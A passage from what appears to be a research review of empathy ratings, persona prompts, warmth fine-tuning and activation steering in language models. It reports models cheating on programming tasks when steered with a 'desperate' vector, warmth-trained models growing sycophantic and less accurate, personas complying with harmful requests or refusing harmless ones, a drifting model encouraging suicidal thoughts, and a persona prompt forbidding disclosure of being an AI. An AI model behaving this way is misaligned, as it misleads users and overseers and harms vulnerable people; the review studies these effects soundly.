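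The experts may not be the right standard. For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine questions with such ratings, crowdworkers agreed with those people more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may be giving high scores out of politeness.

For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a technology company to talk to chatbots about their own work and personal problems and then rate every reply. The employees held 695 conversations over about four weeks. A single poor reply noticeably lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation. GPT-4o later rated 672 of the conversations on a five-level scale and matched the user's rating 48.7% of the time, while always answering "very good" would have matched it 46.7% of the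 time. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with the users', so they gave some indication of which conversations went better. Users' comments mentioned expectations they had never expressed in the chat, which a judge could not learn from the transcript.

As with role-play, model judges agree with people more when the differences in quality are large. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), rankings of 150 conversations by people and by a model judge correlated at 0.85. But when the judge's scores for two conversations differed by one point, people preferred the higher-scoring one 51% of the time. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, found that a model judge's scores correlated with crowdworkers' scores for most chatbots but not for GPT.

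Language models can now score higher than people in such ratings. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, while replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71. The models' replies tended to follow a template, which raters can easily miss when they see one reply at a time. Length may also inflate the scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review that found a tendency to rate longer replies as more empathetic regardless of content. Empathy ratings also don't measure whether advice is correct, which matters because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

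*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that users of an exercise-coaching chatbot benefited from more empathetic replies, even though they struggled to tell apart levels of empathy that a model judge could distinguish. Part of the evidence is that the judge's scores correlated with users' own reports, such as how strongly they intended to follow the chatbot's suggestions. These correlations don't establish that empathy caused the benefit, because users who were already motivated might have had warmer conversations anyway.

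## Personas written into the prompts of large language models

A developer who wants a large language model to sound caring, or to play a character, usually writes this into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It tells the model that it is embodying a named role, describes the character in a paragraph, and instructs the model to answer from the character's perspective and never reveal that it is an AI.

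The prompt doesn't change the model's weights. At turn t the model computes

rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where p is the system prompt, h the conversation so far, u the user's latest message and r the reply. The model reads p along with everything else, so it can affect the probability of every word in the reply. Leaving p empty gives the model's default behavior.

Unlike the networks of 2018, large language models can follow a character description without special training. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) attribute this ability to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow the instructions in a prompt.

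People use persona prompts to have a model play a character or to get better answers. A character prompt supplies information that the model lacks, because nothing in a user's greeting reveals that the reply should come from a vampire. A prompt such as "You are an expert in math" adds no information about the answer, because the correct answer to a math problem is the same whoever gives it. It can help only by making the model use what it already knows more effectively.

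### Roles and factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were mostly relationships, such as mother or boss. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions on 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and others told it who it was talking to.

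Across the models, no role significantly improved accuracy over having no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters were insensitive to all 162 roles. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, gave accuracy only about 0.4 percentage points higher than a mismatched role.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Accuracy rose considerably when they chose the role afterwards, knowing which roles had led to correct answers. They then tried to choose in advance, for instance by taking the role closest in meaning to the question or by training a classifier to predict which roles would work. Most of these methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen they were worse.

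The large gain from choosing the role afterwards may come partly from luck, so it doesn't show that each question has a suitable role. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time, and 162 roles give a model 162 attempts. Its answers under different roles aren't independent guesses, but when it is unsure of an answer, it is likely to be right under at least a few roles by luck, and a classifier can't learn to predict which ones.

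Which role works best also depends on details unrelated to the role itself. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, using five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the wording of the persona, the format of the question and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. This gave 48 settings, all similar to those in earlier research. The best and worst personas for a task changed from one setting to another.

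With the persona fixed, accuracy differed between two randomly chosen settings by an average of 1.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. This is well above the 0.4 points Zheng and colleagues found for matching the role to the subject. Question format mattered more than temperature. A developer who finds the best role by trial and error may therefore have found the best role for only one question format.

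Guerra-Solano and Li also counted the questions a model answered correctly in every setting. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, these made up only 47% of the questions it answered correctly at least once. That is better than it sounds, because each question required 48 correct answers. A model with an independent 98% chance of being right each time would answer only 38% of questions correctly in all 48 settings.

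Still, sensitivity to wording does not fully explain the effect of a role. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. For every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. Some datasets asked about beliefs and values, where a persona can legitimately change the answer, but the pattern also held for math and history.

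### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a persona should do to a model's accuracy before measuring what it does. They set three requirements:

- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
- Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, should make no difference.
- Relevant details, such as education, should change accuracy in the expected direction.

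They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and math. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the first requirement held in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best result came from giving Llama 3.1 70B the role of an expert chosen for each question, which significantly improved accuracy in 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. Gemma 2 27B did badly in the role of a very specialized expert, losing accuracy in 22% of tasks and gaining it in 11%.

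Narrow experts, such as an expert in ancient history or Minoan civilization, helped most. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, had generated the expert descriptions from each question, so some of the benefit may have come from a hint about the topic, especially for the smaller models. Like a predicted emotion label, such a hint can help without adding information. General experts, such as "an expert in math", had a positive but nonsignificant effect on average.

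Irrelevant details such as "Your favorite color is green" did more damage, and could lower accuracy by almost 30 points. In 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, the worst of 12 names or six colors had a significant effect, usually a harmful one. Looking only at the worst case exaggerates the problem, because some of 12 names will do badly by chance, but a regression on all the names and colors also showed a significant average loss of accuracy.

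The third requirement held weakly. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each step up in the persona's education, 0.2 points with each step up in its match with the subject, and 0.8 points with each step up in its specialization. These effects are about as small as the one Zheng and colleagues found for matching roles, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make the models ignore irrelevant details. One prompt stated the three requirements as rules. Another had the model answer without a persona, then revise its answer in character. Both methods helped the models with 70 billion parameters or more but reduced the accuracy of smaller ones. Revising a default answer also weakened the effect of relevant details, which is a drawback for role-play, where a character with little schooling ought to get some questions wrong.

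### Better style, worse recall

To explain the conflicting results, Hu and colleagues propose that personas help with skills learned in instruction tuning, such as format and tone, but interfere with knowledge learned earlier from ordinary text. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

The personas were also tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests that a model judge grades from 1 to 10. With personas, scores rose in five of the eight categories, including extracting information (+0.65) and science and engineering (+0.60), but fell in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and math (−0.10). When asked to write an email to a supervisor, the model added a subject line and a numbered list under the writing persona, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. Another question asked for the probability of rolling a total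 of at least 3 with two dice. The model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but the math persona led it to miscount the outcomes, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

The explanation fits the MMLU results well, but the MT-Bench results support it less strongly. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, so a few grades like those for the dice problem can produce differences this large. The categories also don't divide cleanly into style and knowledge. Reasoning improved while math got worse, and Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better formatting and the decline to damaged logic. Their strongest evidence for a benefit is on safety. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that the model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

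Almost any persona improved the MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science in two models trained on a stronger model's step-by-step solutions. A persona with expertise in the right field was no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra prompt text helped these models, whatever role it described.

### Personas on the models of 2026

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on realistic requests. They collected conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and then a task, and wrote a second version of each without the role. They gave both versions rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required closing phrase or a ban on commas. Another language model then played the user for three to five turns.

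A model judge graded the answers against checklists based on the version without a role, so sounding like the character earned no points. The table shows how adding the persona changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Follows checkable rules | Expert depth | Correctness in the field | Avoids unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
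| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The loss in rule-following is the clearest result. It appeared in all eight models, and a program measured it, so a judge's taste can't explain it. The cause is less clear, but a model playing a cardiologist may write a guideline as a cardiologist would and give less weight to the user's formatting rules, such as a rule against commas.

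The gains in depth depend heavily on the model. All four Qwen models gained 18 to 20 points, while Claude gained nothing and became less accurate. A Qwen model also played the user, and its follow-up questions differed between the two versions because the answers differed. The scores therefore compare whole conversations, which may have gone in different directions.

Ji and colleagues also warn that personas lead models to add unsupported details. In their example, a model given the cardiologist persona writes a more expert guideline on heart failure that cites an invented reference. The averages give this warning little support, since the largest change in any model was 2.5 points and two models improved slightly. The judge could not look anything up, so it measured whether the conversation supported the details, not whether they were true.

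### How a persona fades in a long conversation

Most tests of persona prompts use one question and one answer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested them in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The seven models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small and a large model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and also held the same conversations with no persona.

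There were two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed chats, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented chats, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations with chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers generated each 100-round conversation only once, because holding a new one before every test question would have been impractical. They chose ten evenly spaced points in each conversation, from no rounds to all of them, and placed the conversation up to each point before the questions of five standard tests. For example, a model might answer a safety question as the vampire Lestat with no earlier conversation, then after 11 rounds, then after 22. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the preceding conversation.

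A model judge also rated the replies within the conversations for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role, and all three ratings fell over time. In goal-oriented chats they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, whereas in the interviews they fell significantly only in the last rounds. The models' input limits did not cause the decline, since even the longest conversation fitted easily within them.

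Part of the gap between the two kinds of chat may come from the requests themselves. A question about the distance between the poles gives a model less opportunity to express a character than one about the character's childhood. The fixed test questions avoid this problem, but their results are more mixed. Answers to questions about the character got worse at a similar rate after both kinds of chat. But when the models took a personality test in character, their results moved closer to those of the model with no persona, and more so after goal-oriented chats.

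The models mostly drifted back to their default behavior rather than becoming incoherent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find word patterns that distinguished answers given with a persona from those given without one. For Gemini as Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was typical of the persona and "As an AI" was typical of the default. As the conversations went on, the persona's patterns became rarer and the default ones more common. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns.

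This drift explains why some other scores improved. At the start, the personas gave worse answers to general requests than the default model, but they caught up after long interviews. In goal-oriented chats, quality rose at first and then fell, with or without a persona. These results are less certain than the others because the judge agreed with a human rater only slightly better than chance on general requests. A stricter test, in which a program checks whether answers obey precise rules, also put the personas below the default, but by a few points at most. Ji and colleagues found a much larger gap of 17 to 30 points, perhaps because this test was so hard that even the default models passed only about a quarter of it.

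Safety changed in a similar way. With no earlier conversation, the personas complied with harmful requests more often than the default model. In both kinds of chat, they refused more often as the conversation went on, until they reached the default model's level. For example, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone at the start, but refused it after 102 rounds.

The personas refused harmless requests more often than the default model did, and they refused even more often after interviews, which doesn't fit this pattern of a return to default. After 102 rounds, Gemma as the witch Mary Sibley refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, though it had been willing to at the start. Such refusals became rarer after goal-oriented chats.

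Larger models drifted less from their personas. The researchers ranked the models in three levels, with the smaller model of each family at the bottom, the larger one in the middle and Gemini at the top. Each level up reduced the loss between the first and last rounds by about 14 points out of 100 for ratings within the conversation, and by about 18 points for questions about the character. Gemini still drifted significantly, but newer models may do better.

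Drift matters most when the persona is the purpose of the product. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should ask students guiding questions. If the model returns to its default behavior, it starts giving away the answers, and a test of correctness would not detect the problem.

### A longer description as a remedy

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suspect that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the persona description. They suggest showing the model the description and only those earlier messages that matter for the current question, but they didn't test this.

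*PsyAgent* replaces a short profile with a detailed card. A program first estimates the character's Big Five personality traits, for example by having a model answer a 120-item questionnaire in character. It then generates a background covering education, life experience, social class and cultural tastes, and describes how the character behaves in eight settings, such as work, family and romance. The system can also train a small set of extra weights on examples of such characters.

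Three raters blindly compared pairs of conversations for 30 characters in three situations. With PsyAgent, the average rating for consistency across turns rose from 4.07 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.60 to 1.05), and naturalness rose by 0.29. The PsyAgent version used the additional weights as well as the card, so it is unclear which of them helped. Each conversation had only four model replies, too few to test whether the method prevents the drift that appears after seven or more rounds.

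A separate experiment changed only the description in the prompt. Four models received conversations from ConvAI2, once with the original profile and once with a card made from it.

| Model | Perplexity, profile → card | Bits saved per token | Hits@1 (%), profile → card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.50 → 41.20 | 0.045 | 22.0 → 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.60 → 30.90 | 0.032 | 26.5 → 27.8 |
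| Qwen3 4B | 29.40 → 28.90 | 0.025 | 27.1 → 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.10 → 26.80 | 0.016 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

The card improved every score, even though the program made it from the profile and the people who wrote the true replies had seen only the profile. The card must therefore help by making the profile easier to use, which would also explain why the gain shrinks as the models grow.

This evidence about scale is only suggestive. The table has four models from two families, all small by current standards, and gives no margins of error. It also includes no test without a persona, so it concerns only the value of a longer description and can't show whether larger models need personas less. The effect of model size itself is much clearer. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters with the original profile lowered the bits per token by 0.65, about 14 times the reduction from the card in the smallest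 model. In 2020, Boyd and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they added a speaker's old Reddit comments.

Judges' grades on PersonaGym also show a smaller gain from the card in larger models. The card raised the average score out of 5 by 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 0.07 for the 3-billion one and 0.02 for the 8-billion one. The last gain could be due to chance.

Larger models aren't better at every aspect of playing a persona, however. *PsyAgent* gave models target scores for the big five traits, without a card, and then had them answer the questionnaire in character. Some larger models came less close to the targets than smaller ones. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version scored 66.1 out of 100 for closeness, while its 4-billion-parameter version scored 70.5. *PsyAgent* suggests that larger models may fall back more readily on the cautious manner of a general assistant,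 as the characters in the long conversations did.

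## Training or steering a model towards warmth and other traits

A system prompt leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also give a model a trait through further training, or by adjusting the numbers inside the network while it writes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that they then gave more wrong answers. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's beliefs whether or not they are true. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

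### Fine-tuning for warmth

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite, in a warmer style, all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations with users. They told it to show empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write informally, like a trusted friend, while keeping all the facts and adding little length. The preprint includes the full instructions.

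The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, five models on the small set of rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. A program measured warmth by comparing how probable each reply was after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

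The test used 500 questions from each of three collections and all 125 from a fourth. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. The researchers checked its marking against human marking.

| Questions | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and false stories | 5.4 |
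| MedQA | Medical exam cases, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for model and task, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise in error rate at 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the averages in the table.

They then repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the answer. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

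In another version the user suggested a wrong answer, for example "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Extra sycophancy accounts for only roughly 4 points of this gap, because the warm models were already about 7 points worse when the user suggested nothing.

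### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU's exam questions and on school math problems, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

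In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on rewritten conversations doesn't necessarily make these models less accurate.

The cold control leaves some uncertainty about how much of the accuracy loss comes from warmth. Training on direct answers may improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama, and that could hide damage from the training data. For GPT-4o, the cold training also needed a lower learning rate than the warm training, so the model's weights may have changed less. A more neutral control would train on the same conversations with their tone unchanged.

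### A reply with a tone-neutral control

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control on three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one made every reply warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject. The table averages their results over the three models. The first four rows are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

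| Test | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| MASK, honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| CounselBench, empathy score | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as training on the warm ones did. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which are long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions. At least for small models, a fall in accuracy after warmth training is therefore weak evidence that the warmth caused it.

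Shi and colleagues' conclusion that warmth is not the root cause goes further than their evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Any fine-tuning may simply harm small models more. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found most of the harm in free-text answers and little in the multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues also could not detect much extra sycophancy, because their models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time even before training.

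Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that tone matters for honesty. When they repeated the experiment with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, most of the damage disappeared. But in both experiments, all three models had lower MASK honesty scores with uniform warmth than with an adapted tone.

Emotional messages also have less uniform effects than the sadness result suggests. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, medical reasoning accuracy fell in five of six models, but honesty on the MASK benchmark rose in all six. The untrained Llama sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by recommending crisis support instead of answering it.

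### The case for warmth

*EmoMed* and the study of an exercise-coaching chatbot suggest that users value a caring manner. Their results concern preferences and intentions, so they can't show whether the benefits outweigh a higher error rate. They do suggest that users would lose something they value if every chatbot were made cold.

Developers could try to limit warmth to the conversations that need it. With GPT-4o mini, Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt asking for warmth only when the user brought up emotional matters scored highest on TriviaQA of the eight prompts they tried. However, as the table shows, training for an adapted tone lowered the average empathy score on CounselBench below its starting level, even though the benchmark consists of mental-health questions, where warmth is appropriate.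 Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

### How a steering vector works

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A transformer has a series of layers, and each layer produces an activation with thousands of numbers for every token. The usual method has three steps:

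1. Run the model on examples with and without the trait, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector v.
3. While the model writes, replace each activation x at that layer with x + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed the difference in activations from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged this difference over many examples, which reduces the influence of details unrelated to the trait.

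Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two warm replies give (4, 2) and (6, 4), which average (5, 3). Two neutral replies give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The warmth vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). If the next activation is (1, 4), steering with α = 1 changes it to (4, 5), and α = −1 changes it to (−2, 3). The remaining layers use the changed activation, so the model assigns different probabilities to the next word.

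Warmth can also be measured by projecting an activation onto the same vector. This means multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the vector's length, here √10. The original activation (1, 4) scores 7/√10, or 2.2, and the steered one scores 17/√10, or 5.4.

The vectors for different traits can overlap. If the vector for sycophancy were (2, 2), adding the warmth vector would also raise the sycophancy score by 8/√8, or 2.8. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found such an overlap in Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. Steering against sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46 but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector at the same time brought warmth back only to 30. When they instead gave each activation a separate coordinate for each trait and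 set the two independently, warmth reached 43, with sycophancy at 51.5.

Steering towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, but the score already had little room to rise. Other evidence suggests that friendliness and false agreement are at least partly separable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the directions for agreeing with a true statement and agreeing with a false one were nearly identical in a model's early layers but diverged sharply in the middle layers. The direction for flattering praise was almost unrelated to either.

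Steering too strongly makes replies worse overall. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four models and seven behaviors to find the strongest steering that kept the loss of general ability within a fixed limit. When the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points, and was only slightly higher with a limit of five.

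### Anthropic's persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, automated the search for these directions and tested it on traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the same procedure, combining 20 prompts with five versions of an instruction to show the trait, which gives 100 sample replies per trait.

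Researchers can use persona vectors to detect unwanted changes during fine-tuning. If a model's activations move towards the sycophancy vector, for example, the model is probably becoming more sycophantic. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used the vectors to monitor such shifts and to correct them during or after training.

One correction is to subtract the unwanted trait's vector whenever the model writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, training should change the weights less in that direction. Removing the vector should then remove much of the sycophancy.

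Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that Anthropic's researchers recommend the preventative method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. This is only limited reassurance, because the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also mostly kept their MMLU scores but made more mistakes in open-ended answers. Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering to three models and found that it changed how often the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait.

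A vector for a general role can sometimes replace one made for a specific trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The skeptic and judge vectors added no errors on 16 factual questions, but that is too few questions to rule out a loss of accuracy like the one from warmth training.

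### Emotion vectors in Claude

Earlier chatbots such as ECM received an emotion label as an extra input. Large language models learn to represent emotions without this label, because how people feel often helps predict what they write. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) locates such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

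The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. Each emotion's vector is the average of the activations over its stories minus the average over all emotions, with patterns common in emotionally neutral text removed. These vectors respond to the meaning of a message as well as its words. For example, the emotion scores changed with the dose of painkiller a user reported taking, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

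Steering Claude by adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made it more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user said their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a profound gift. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the idea more bluntly, and with "calm" subtracted, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

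The vectors affected the model's behavior as well as its tone. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating.

These experiments show that the representations help cause the replies, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the replies changed too. The experiments don't show that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. They use the term "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior modeled on those of people experiencing an emotion. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a high score for "sad" may only mean that the text is about a sad person.

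*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the comparison with how human emotions function. Emotions in people and animals reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no such reorganization in Claude. This objection applies to the word "emotion", not to the steering results.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is about to produce. They found no lasting internal state that would amount to a mood. Claude can still write as a consistently sad character, because at each word it can use earlier parts of the conversation. A developer who wants a mood with inertia would need something like the stored values in *Sentipolis*.

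*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar structure in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, which organized emotions by valence and arousal. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it tested. However, its main figures measure changes in activation, which are weaker evidence of how the replies would strike a reader.

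### The direction of the default assistant

A chatbot without a persona prompt still has a character, usually that of a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five prompts per role. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference, which they call the Assistant Axis, is close to the direction along which the roles differ most.

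Steering the activations away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when they were prompted to play a villain.

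Lu and colleagues also measured how the models moved along this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

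This seems to contradict Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that prompted characters drift back towards the default assistant. The user's messages may explain both results. Lu and colleagues could predict a reply's position on the axis fairly well from the latest user message, and practical requests moved the models towards the assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that personas faded sooner when the user made practical requests.

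To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for the activation's projection onto the axis. If h is the activation and v the axis, scaled to length 1, the program computes

new h = h − v × min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection. With τ at 2, a projection of 0.5 rises to 2, while a projection of 3 stays the same. The method therefore intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. Applied to several layers at once, it reduced harmful answers to villain prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the results on new ones may be somewhat worse. It would also be the wrong tool for a product whose purpose is to play a character.

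### Training and steering compared with prompting

A persona prompt can fade over a long conversation. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on a prompt, and steering acts on every new token, so both should last longer. But Lu and colleagues found that even the default character, which comes from extensive training, can slip within 15 turns. Steering is the easiest of the three to adjust during a conversation, since a program can change α or set it to zero at any point.

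All three methods can make a model less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, the losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, though they reached 14 points for Qwen when the user held a false belief. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but that most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one. A prompt can also improve accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) challenged a model's answers over several turns. At the end, 81.9% of the answers were correct with an "objective" persona, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% with a strongly sycophantic persona.

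The effect of a prompt is the easiest to measure, because the researcher can remove the prompt and ask the same question again. Fine-tuning requires a second model trained on comparable data, and the results depend heavily on which data is chosen, as the dispute over warmth illustrates. Steering requires access to the model's activations. It gives the researcher a numerical setting and an internal score, but the same strength can have very different effects for different traits. The internal score can also reveal influences that a reader would miss. On one of the programming tasks, adding the "desperate" vector raised Claude's rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, with no visible sign of desperation in the text.

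## User memories and retrieved facts as outside information

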